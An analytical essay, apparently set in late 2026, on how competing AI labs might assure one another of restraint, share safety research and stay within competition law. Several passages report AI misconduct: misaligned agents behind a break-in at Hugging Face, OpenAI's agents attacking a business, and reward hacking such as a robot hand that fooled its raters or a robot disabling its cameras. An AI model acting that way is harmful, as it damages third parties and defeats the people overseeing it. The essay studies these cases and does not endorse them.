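Grace also made a more detailed model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one example, the rival puts everything into speed, and an AI built without safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The other player's best choice is to put everything into safety, even though this gives up a 50% chance of being first. Half of the benefit of its safety work reaches the rival, and it would rather the rival win with a fairly safe AI than win itself with an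 unsafe one.

This depends on two generous assumptions. First, the cautious lab thinks its rival would use a safe AI almost as well as it would, so losing the race would be only slightly worse than winning. Second, the rival adopts the safety research, which it may not bother to do if it thinks the danger is small. If the rival ignored the research completely, the cautious lab would have given up its chance of winning for nothing.

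## How labs could assure one another of restraint

A lab that would hold back if its rivals did needs evidence that they will. A lab that means to race has just as much reason to promise restraint as one that doesn't, so a promise reassures rivals only if they can check it and if breaking it would hurt the lab that made it. Mutual assurance is a convenient name for arrangements through which labs give one another this evidence.

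In the previous section's stag hunt, a lab should cooperate if it is more than 67% sure that its rival will too. Suppose lab A starts out 50% sure that lab B will cooperate. A promise from lab B leaves lab A at 50% if lab B would make it whether or not it meant to keep it. But suppose lab B is inspected, and that careful labs pass the inspection 90% of the time and careless ones 30% of the time (invented numbers). If lab B passes, lab A can be 75% sure that it will cooperate, and should cooperate too. If careless labs passed 60% of the time, a pass would raise lab A's confidence only to 60%, and it should still race.

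In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab gains by cheating even if it trusts its rival to be careful, so cooperation requires penalties as well as trust. In the previous section's example, the gain from cheating on a careful rival is 1. If the penalty is 2 and inspectors catch 30% of cheats, the expected penalty is only 0.6, and the lab still does better by cheating. If they catch 60%, the expected penalty rises to 1.2, and a lab that trusts its rival enough will cooperate.

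### What the 2019 paper proposed

Besides joint safety research, Askell and colleagues proposed three strategies for getting labs to cooperate, and linked each to the five factors that make cooperation more attractive.

| Strategy | Factors it should change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | All five | Labs learn that their rivals also worry about accidents |
| Openness to oversight | High trust, low exposure, low advantage | A lab explains its release decisions or lets in outside visitors |
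| Rewards for high standards | All five | Careful labs get early access to new computing hardware |

Some labs may race because they are wrong about the payoffs. They may think they can safely ignore the risks, care too much about their rank and too little about how well they do in absolute terms, or believe their interests conflict more than they do. Askell and colleagues want people to correct such mistakes and labs to publicise the worries they share, since two labs might both be willing to hold back without knowing that the other is too. This strategy works only if the truth is encouraging, and it would backfire if a rival did think the danger was small.

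A lab that is open about its work gives rivals a way to check its restraint. It can start by publishing how it makes decisions, then explain particular releases, invite visitors, and pay outsiders to find faults in its systems. Askell and colleagues don't want labs to publish everything, because some models are easy to misuse and some data is private. But they note that some parties in debates about autonomous weapons have cited the difficulty of monitoring others as a reason to reject strict rules.

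They think openness is most powerful when two parties increase it step by step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two labs each have ten facts about their safety testing. A lab loses 1 point for each fact it discloses and gains 2 for each fact it learns from the other. If both disclose everything at once, each gains 10 points, but a lab that secretly withholds its own facts gains 20. If they instead disclose one fact each at a time and stop as soon as either holds back, a lab that cheats in the first exchange saves 1 point but misses the 9 it would have gained from the later exchanges. A lab can still gain by cheating in the last exchange, since there are no later ones to miss, so the method works best if neither lab knows when the exchanges will end.

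Gradual exchange reduces what a lab can gain by cheating at any one stage. Askell and colleagues add that it makes each lab more confident that the other will cooperate. They classify this effect as "shared downside", although it seems closer to trust.

The proposed rewards range from praise to money, and careless labs would also face legal penalties. Well-designed rewards could improve all five factors, so the list of factors is little help in choosing between rewards.

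*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Brundage and a large group of co-authors, listed ways for developers to make claims about their systems that outsiders can verify. It suggested independent audits, payments to people who find safety flaws, a shared record of incidents, and better measurement of the computing power a project uses.

*The Windfall Clause*, by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, set out a promise to share enormous profits, and Bova and colleagues later modelled this promise. It would apply only to profits that amounted to a substantial share of the world economy. The promise is easy to sign while such profits are far off, but it might be hard to enforce against a company that had become that rich.

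### Why the nuclear industry may have done better than the chemical industry

Askell and colleagues point to two American industries that tried to police themselves. Electric utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. INPO inspects plants and helps operators share good practices. Chemical companies have a programme called Responsible Care. Askell and colleagues write that observers generally consider INPO more successful.

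Their tentative explanation is that a government regulator backs INPO but not Responsible Care. Under an agreement with INPO, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can keep watch over the programme and impose serious penalties. They cite King and Lenox's (2000) study of the chemical programme to support the idea that self-regulation may need sanctions to succeed.

AI labs might gain less from a body like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities set up in 1979 to improve safety at their nuclear plants, even if a regulator backed it. Most utilities at the time sold electricity in their own regions and hardly competed, so a plant operator lost few customers by being more careful than the rest. The operators also had a strong common interest in safety, since an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. AI labs share some of that interest, but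 they compete for the same customers.

### A letter and a three-step plan

In the summer of 2026, people inside the labs began asking for something like mutual assurance. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of the most advanced models without stopping it. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives.

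They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for slowing down, because each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They weren't yet asking anyone to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem and adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked about the "need" to slow down.

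The letter gave every lab evidence that people at its rivals shared its worries, the main benefit Askell and colleagues had wanted from accurate beliefs. The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. He quotes an early count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its subsidiary DeepMind; xAI was notably absent. The percentages are rough because the staff totals come from LinkedIn.

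The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the letter's signatories disagreed. One OpenAI employee thought the world might soon want an indefinite ban on AI development, while another signatory opposed stopping. A rival could learn from the letter that its competitors were worried, but not what would make them slow down.

In a statement on the New York State Assembly website in early September (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately.

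Anthropic's chief executive answered on 12 September with a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a more capable swarm of misaligned agents might do. He thought a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but he believed that by 2026 an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

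His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading lab gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The evaluators were the only part of the plan to which Anthropic committed itself. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objects that letting others watch Anthropic would not itself slow it down, and that every part of the plan that would do so depended on somebody else. Amodei calls the evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a lab does what it claims.

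Amodei's rivals were friendly but promised little. Altman agreed on the need for pacing and said OpenAI would also let in evaluators. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the full plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little to slow a race in which labs use their newest models to build the next ones, and outsiders would know less about how far it had gone.

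### The White House accord

On 29 September six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. They were the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of the whole system.

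The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text, which leaves open the possibility of turning the commitments into law.

So far this looks more like Responsible Care than INPO. The six companies have no common inspector and no regulator that can punish a breach. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they also haven't settled on a single testing method, so a company can't tell whether its own auditor would have approved a rival's safeguards. None of the four commitments includes a deadline or a duty to publish the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead,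 project optimism and police yourselves." The commitments also don't cover speed, and in Gan's model, audits without a common limit on speed remove only part of the danger.

### How much evaluators could see by December

The embedded evaluators soon began work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report from 15 October, describes how METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, works inside Anthropic. Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

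Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings but can insist on narrowly defined redactions. METR may question a redaction in public without revealing the withheld information. Without this right, rivals couldn't tell a redaction that protects a trade secret from one that hides a dangerous practice. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, needs approval to publish.

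Reuters reported that, during difficult negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, although Anthropic later became more flexible. Both labs also choose their own reviewers, which gives reviewers who want to be invited back a reason to be lenient.

Six people may also be too few. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that bank regulators place inside banks. But Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that large banks get whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. He would treat METR's findings as the results of a pilot. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, posted in early December, thezvi credits the labs with letting evaluators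 in but argues that the labs aren't giving the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect.

METR's work can still help rivals trust Anthropic, because Anthropic's claims about its own practices are more believable when an outsider can publish bad news. But rivals also need to know that Anthropic keeps to a shared standard. The accord's signatories agreed to work on such standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei also welcomed a new hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents. Neither the accord nor the hotline limits how fast a lab can work.

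### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped on their own

Both labs had already held something back that year without any agreement, and Anthropic announced further measures with Amodei's second essay.

| Lab | What it stopped or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of its model Mythos | February to June 2026 |
| OpenAI | Part of its training | Two weeks, announced in August |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
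| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in research on more capable successors | 14 days after training |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it can detect misuse better |

OpenAI paused partly to fix a problem of its own, after its agents had attacked another business, so rivals couldn't infer much from the pause about how the company would behave without such an incident. OpenAI released GPT-6 in September.

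Anthropic's delay to pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training in which a model acquires its basic abilities, looks more like a voluntary sacrifice. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. He said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow. Smaller research projects continued, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) says they would make up for some of the lost time.

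A six-week delay is modest for society but large for a lab. Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up nearly half of it. The company had listed on the stock market 11 days before the news, and its shares rose about 7% that morning. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the delay.

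There is little sign that competitors slowed down in response. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Altman and Brockman published their own statement within hours of Amodei's second essay, but they proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Anthropic also kept selling new products, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and updating its Fable and Mythos models in November, before its stock market listing.

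Release dates are a poor measure of a lab's pace, because a model released in November may have finished training months earlier. If rivals delayed a training run that autumn, the delay might not affect releases until 2027. Records of when each lab started its largest training runs would be much better evidence, and embedded evaluators could confirm them.

### Whether anyone can check the delay

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a personal blog post, argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The company also decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough and which research counts as safety work during the 14-day wait.

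There is some evidence that the delay was real. In its stock market filing of 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Even the blog's sceptical author therefore believes that there was some delay. The filing is a good example of an assurance backed by a penalty, but securities law protects investors from being misled and gives rival labs no way to check how careful Anthropic is.

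Amodei mainly proposes making the measures compulsory. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and to let the authorities block the training or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. He also wants to make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. A law would add penalties, but inspectors would still have to recognise a bad report. According to thezvi, Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy a California law while keeping another for its own use, and a less willing company could produce risk reports that look complete but reveal little.

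### Labs outside the agreement

One fast lab can spoil an agreement among slower ones. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but didn't sign the accord, and no Chinese or European lab is part of it. Signatories can also leave without penalty.

Amodei thinks other labs will copy some good practices voluntarily. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. This would be one of the social rewards that Askell and colleagues recommended. But his account is the only evidence of this effect, and thezvi suspects that some recruits name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. A lab can also adopt a popular practice without slowing down. Amodei says only a law can ensure that everyone complies.

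An American law would not bind Chinese labs. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei estimated that American labs were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead, or an eighth of a twelve-month one. A 90-day wait could use up a six-month lead in two generations of models, if it delayed each generation by the full 90 days and Chinese labs kept up their pace.

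Amodei would protect the American lead by restricting exports of advanced chips to China and making American models harder to steal or copy. His critic thezvi thinks the lead is large enough to allow more caution than Amodei proposes. But the export controls make an agreement to slow down harder to reach, because a country has little reason to join a slowdown that it expects its rival to use against it. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

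The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement before either side needs one. That seems sensible, since it asks neither country to slow down yet and would suit the gradual exchange that Askell and colleagues describe. Verification would be difficult because satellites could count missile silos but can't see what a data centre is training. Amodei compares a limit on self-improving AI to the SALT treaties, which capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles, and describes such a limit as barely possible.

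### Whether the leaders would be protecting themselves

Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI commercially and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first called for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition encourages a race to the bottom, but doesn't think the winning company, or the industry as a whole, should set the pace. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, expects that regulating labs with large legal teams would let those labs write the rules and keep newcomers out. He also complains that Amodei has no plan for controlling the regulators.

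Amodei agrees that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. His proposed rules would apply only to companies with models at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies that follow the rules to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company that wanted only to protect itself would probably ask for the opposite on both points.

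A challenger would still face the full cost of complying with the rules just as it became a serious competitor, while Anthropic already has the staff and evaluators to comply. An equal waiting period would also tend to preserve the labs' current ranking, because a lab two months behind would still be two months behind afterward. Safety rules can be worth having even if they help the leading labs, but that advantage is a good reason to have someone else write them.

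## Sharing safety research among competing labs

A lab can share its safety research to make its rivals safer without asking them to slow down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lab A has a method that halves the risk of a model causing a catastrophe, and that lab B's next model carries a 4% risk without it. If lab A would lose 100 points from a catastrophe at either lab, giving lab B the method is worth 2 points to lab A. Lab A would still gain by sharing if the method also helped lab B take customers worth 1 point from it, but would do better to keep the method secret if those customers were worth 3 points.

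Shared research also makes it cheaper for a rival to be careful. In the earlier stag hunt, a lab had to be 67% sure of its rival before it cooperated. If shared methods make careful development half a point cheaper, that threshold falls to 50%. In the prisoner's dilemma, where cheating on a careful rival pays one point more than cooperating, safety would have to become more than a full point cheaper before trust could help at all. (In some race models, labs also spend part of any safety gain on speed.)

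Askell and colleagues also hoped that working together would build trust, because researchers who meet and publish together know what the other lab is working on. In 2019 they found little joint research between institutions. Managers didn't want to publish some results early or at all, and ideas, data and code were hard to separate from product plans. Askell and colleagues suggested starting with work that many labs could use, such as common benchmarks, datasets for safety research, defences against fake media, and formal verification (proving mathematically that a system stays within set limits).

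OpenAI had already made a related promise in its 2018 charter. It expected to publish less of its research for safety and security reasons, "while increasing the importance of sharing safety, policy, and standards research". It also committed to getting other developers to adopt its safety research. Keeping this promise requires a lab to distinguish safety research from its other research.

### Two early collaborations

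One of the first joint efforts was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a list of problems written by a team from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The team wanted to shift discussion of AI accidents from superintelligence to faults that researchers could study in existing systems. Their running example was an office cleaning robot.

| Problem | How the cleaning robot might go wrong |
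|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route |
| Reward hacking | It switches off its cameras so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | It throws away a phone because nobody can check every decision |
| Safe exploration | It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | It uses office habits on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

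Obvious safety fixes can fail. If designers penalise a robot for any change to its surroundings, it may also try to stop people from changing them. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues, proposes experiments for each problem it describes, so a researcher at any lab could start work on one.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave labs a reason to care about one another's accidents by warning that even small ones could cause a "justified loss of trust in automated systems". Google Brain encouraged the researchers to publish it. Its list of problems gave rival labs a shared vocabulary but very little that would help them build a stronger product. Researchers still used the list years later, although *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the problems with real cases and found aspects that existing frameworks didn't adequately cover.

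The second collaboration, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), produced a working method for training systems on tasks whose goals are hard to write down. Christiano and Amodei, who had both worked on the 2016 list, were by then at OpenAI, and three of their co-authors were at DeepMind.

In their method, a person watches two clips of a system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A separate neural network learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score, and the system learns to behave in ways that score highly. The person then judges clips of the new behaviour. If two clips have total scores of r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

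exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

With scores of 3 and 2, this is 73%. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers it to 71%.

The researchers used 700 human comparisons for a set of simulated robot tasks, which take less than an hour at three to five seconds each. About an hour of feedback was also enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, although nobody knew how to write a formula that would reward one. This was a partial answer to the problem of scalable oversight, since people judged less than 1% of what the system did.

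The collaboration built less trust between the labs' leaders. Sutskever and Brockman wrote their letter about the danger of a Hassabis dictatorship three months after the paper appeared. The researchers may well have trusted each other, but they didn't decide how hard their companies would compete.

### Bostrom's case for sharing some things and not others

Krakovna (2016) noted in *Clopen AI* that the AI safety community disagreed about how open labs should be, and that many in it feared a few people would control AGI. The most detailed analysis was Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, which began as a 2016 technical report and appeared in a journal the next year.

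Bostrom thought openness does good in the short term, because more people can use a lab's code and findings at almost no extra cost once they are released. He expected the effect to be small because so much was already public. Over a longer period, openness could reduce investment, since a company earns less from an idea that everyone can copy. But companies would still have reasons to publish, because copying takes time, which gives the inventor a head start, and the best young researchers want to work where they can build a reputation. Bostrom guessed that a lab that chose to be more open would speed up progress, but that the effect of a rule forcing openness on everyone was unclear.

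He worried most about the final stage of the race. If all labs have the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so the leader's margin shrinks. A lab that needs six more months to make a finished system safe can take them if it has a large lead, but in a close race the delay would let somebody less careful overtake it. The same applies if safety makes a system worse, for example by making it run a hundred times slower.

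Openness would also let more outsiders work on safety. Bostrom thought this might help safety more than capability, because a lab can more easily fool itself about whether its system is safe than about whether it works, and because outsiders are more likely than a company's own staff to work on a public good. But he expected safety work to be fairly open anyway, so greater openness about AI in general could speed up other AI work more than safety work.

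Bostrom therefore distinguished between kinds of openness. He called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good" as long as it doesn't reveal too much about other things. He thought openness about algorithms and code was much riskier near the end of the race, but less so early on, when the information would have plenty of time to spread anyway. A lab could start open and close later, but its early openness would then not be a credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI.

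Sharing a safety method can have a drawback even if it reveals nothing else. Bostrom warned that labs using the same code may build systems with the same flaw, and labs using the same safeguard may also share its flaws. If three labs each use a different safeguard with an independent 10% chance of failing, there is a 27% chance that at least one fails but only a 0.1% chance that all three do. If they share one safeguard, both chances are 10%. Sharing is better if a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, but worse if the safe systems could contain an unsafe one.

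### Human feedback as safety research and as a product

Bostrom's distinction works for the list of problems illustrated with a cleaning robot, but it is much harder to apply to the 2017 method. He defined the control problem as designing AI that does what its designers intend. Customers want that too, so some solutions to the control problem will also have commercial value.

At the start of their paper, Christiano and colleagues gave as motives their concerns about systems whose objectives differ from people's values, and also said that learning hard-to-specify goals would greatly expand what reinforcement learning could do. Later work on the method moved from games to language. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) cites a 2018 sequel on Atari games, again with Leike, Legg and Amodei among its authors, and a 2020 paper on summarising text, co-written by Amodei and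 Christiano, among others.

In 2022, OpenAI reported in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT later that year.

On one reading, safety researchers gave the whole industry a technique it needed to build a mass-market product. GPT-3 could write well but often ignored what users asked for. Training with human feedback made such models pleasant to use, which attracted customers and investors and intensified the race. The safety gain may also have been smaller than it looked, because people can reward only what they notice. In an experiment OpenAI described in 2017, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to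 be grasping the object.

Christiano defended research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in his 2023 essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers had to try the simplest plausible method first to learn where it fails and develop better ones. He also thought the research had only a modest commercial effect, since training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. In his view, labs would have adopted RLHF anyway as it became more valuable.

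The last argument weakens both the case for sharing and the case against it. If others would have developed the method two years later, publishing it brought both the commercial and the safety benefits forward by two years. The choice was then between two more years of practice with an imperfect safety method and two years of weaker competition. Nobody has measured either, and ChatGPT's success also depended on larger models and a free, simple website. The method does seem to have helped competition, as the first reading claims, but that doesn't mean the labs should have kept it secret, because secrecy would have given one lab a better product and left everyone else with models that were harder to control.

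The safety and commercial uses of research remain difficult to separate. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* reproduces a report in which OpenAI lists aligning its models to human preferences among its practices for dealing with risk. That training also makes the models useful to paying customers.

A more practical test than "safety or capability" is to ask what a careless lab could do with the work.

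| Safety work | Use to a careful rival | Use to a careless one |
|---|---|---|
| List of unsolved problems | Suggests what to study | Very little |
| Test for dangerous abilities | Shows when a model needs safeguards | Lets it train a model to pass |
| Warning about a way round safeguards | Gives it time to fix the same weakness | Shows how to attack other labs' models |
| Training on human preferences | Makes a model easier to control | Makes a model easier to sell |

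### What labs share now

The main standing arrangement is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their safeguards, attempts to misuse their models, and the models' dangerous abilities. Labs can send these warnings, which are in the third row of the table, privately to rivals they trust. But the exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often members warn each other or leave something out. The six members in 2025 also didn't include xAI or any Chinese lab.

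In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and they published the results that August. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often but made more mistakes. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse.

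A competitor's tests can find faults that a lab misses because it has designed its training around its own tests. But when Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, the models were already on sale, so the exchange couldn't delay a release. Shortly before the results appeared, Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaking Claude's terms of use and cut off its ordinary access, but still allowed access for safety tests.

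Labs also publish alignment methods that anyone can use. Anthropic has described how a model can criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles, and OpenAI has described how to train a model to reason about safety rules before replying. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere jointly urged developers to preserve their ability to monitor the reasoning that models write out before answering.

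OpenAI's stated commitment to sharing has become less specific. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, says the company expects periods when it will need to work with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could mean deeper cooperation than swapping papers, but the document doesn't repeat the charter's promise to share safety research. OpenAI had not withdrawn that promise, since the charter was still on its website in June. OpenAI's *Public policy agenda*, published the same month, supports more information-sharing on cybersecurity between governments, researchers and industry.

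### What they keep back

The leading labs usually publish the idea behind a safety method but not the data, code and settings a rival would need to reproduce it exactly. Some of this is ordinary commercial secrecy. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it hid from users the model's full reasoning, which outside safety researchers would most like to study, and cited competitive advantage as one reason.

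Some secrecy protects the public, because a detailed account of how to get past a safeguard would help attackers until every lab had fixed the problem, and training data may contain private information. Askell and colleagues thought labs could sometimes share a risky system with a few partners instead of releasing it publicly, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Competition law may also limit what rivals can tell each other.

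Secrecy about accidents is harder to defend, because an incident report can describe what went wrong without revealing the model's design. Other labs can't learn from the testing incidents that California accuses OpenAI of keeping from the public, unless OpenAI told them privately. But an incident report can embarrass a lab and help people sue it, so labs have selfish reasons to share their methods more readily than their failures.

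### Whether sharing has changed what rivals do

Training with human feedback is the clearest case of rivals adopting a shared safety method. Anthropic and DeepMind both published work in 2022 on chatbots trained this way, before ChatGPT had shown how popular such a product could be. But publication may have mattered less than the people who already knew the method. Bostrom had pointed out that ideas also spread when staff change jobs. Both companies employed people who had helped write the 2017 paper, and Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI and later to Anthropic.

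The 2025 tests are no better evidence of a change. OpenAI said that GPT-5, released that August, resisted misuse better and flattered users less. But the company must have done most of the work on GPT-5 before it saw Anthropic's results, and it had commercial reasons to fix both faults anyway. And if every major lab already knew of the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, as OpenAI claims, that knowledge did not prevent the break-in.

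If a lab adopted a method that costs it money, that would be much stronger evidence, because better sales couldn't explain the decision. Internal records could show whether a lab delayed a release or changed its training after a rival's warning. The Frontier Model Forum could also publish anonymous figures on how many warnings its members had exchanged and how long they took to fix each weakness. If members fixed these weaknesses sooner than comparable labs outside the forum, sharing would be a plausible cause, although labs that join may already be more careful.

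## Whether competition law allows labs to agree on safety

Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output, which could include agreeing to delay a release for safety reasons. Suppose two labs each plan to release a model in March, but agree to wait until June so that both can finish testing. Their customers wait three more months for the new models, just as they would if the labs had agreed to the delay only to avoid competing.

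Members of a price-fixing cartel are often in a prisoner's dilemma too, since each could earn more by undercutting the others. Customers benefit when the members can't trust one another, so the law makes their agreements unenforceable and punishes them for making any. Labs trying to escape a race to the bottom need the kind of trust that the law is meant to prevent, but in their case the public might benefit.

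### European law and its exemption

Askell and colleagues addressed competition law briefly in 2019, requiring that joint work between labs be lawful and favour competition, but they did not say which of their proposals would qualify. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examined that question for 14 forms of cooperation, from exchanging information to promising to share enormous profits. Hua was a competition lawyer whose past clients included Google, and Belfield studied catastrophic risks at Cambridge. They concluded that none of the 14 should raise serious concerns if labs structure them carefully.

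Hua and Belfield concentrated on the European Union because its competition law reaches foreign companies with customers there. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. If that is an agreement's object, regulators needn't show that it did any harm. Hua and Belfield's examples of such agreements include limiting output, paying a rival to delay a product, and exchanging information that makes rivals' behaviour less uncertain. The ban on exchanging such information is a problem for mutual assurance, because a lab in a stag hunt needs to be less uncertain about what its rival will do.

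Informal understandings count as agreements under Article 101, and so do agreements that nobody carries out. OpenAI's pledge to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to success is only a promise by one company. If a rival made the same pledge in return, the two might already have an agreement, years before either had to stop competing.

An agreement that restricts competition can still be lawful if it meets four conditions, which the companies have to prove. For the three-month delay, the labs would need to show roughly the following:

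| Condition | What the labs would have to show |
|---|---|
| The agreement improves products or technical progress | The delay makes models safer, and by about how much |
| Consumers get a fair share of the benefit | Customers gain more from safer models than they lose by waiting |
| The restriction is indispensable | Each lab could not have done the same testing alone |
| Competition continues | Enough rivalry remains in the market, inside or outside the agreement |

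The second condition is hard to meet if most of the people at risk are not customers. Hua and Belfield note that some competition scholars want to count benefits to society as a whole, but the traditional focus is on consumers. For the third condition, the labs could cite the theory of a race to the bottom. Anthropic's decision to delay its next model without an agreement weakens that argument, though a lab might be able to delay for six weeks on its own but not for six months.

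EU fines for breaking competition law can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, which for OpenAI would be about $5 billion at its autumn 2026 rate of sales. Private claims can be larger. Hua and Belfield cite a British claim against Mastercard for £14 billion on behalf of 46 million consumers. They warn that legal uncertainty could put companies off cooperating even if nobody ever investigates them.

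### Why American courts may not accept safety as a defence

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually apply the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. But they treat a few kinds of agreement, including price fixing and plain restrictions on output, as illegal "per se", without that weighing. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks the choice between these two tests would decide a case about an agreement between labs to slow down. If a court saw the agreement as a plain restriction on output, a safety justification would be unlikely to save it.

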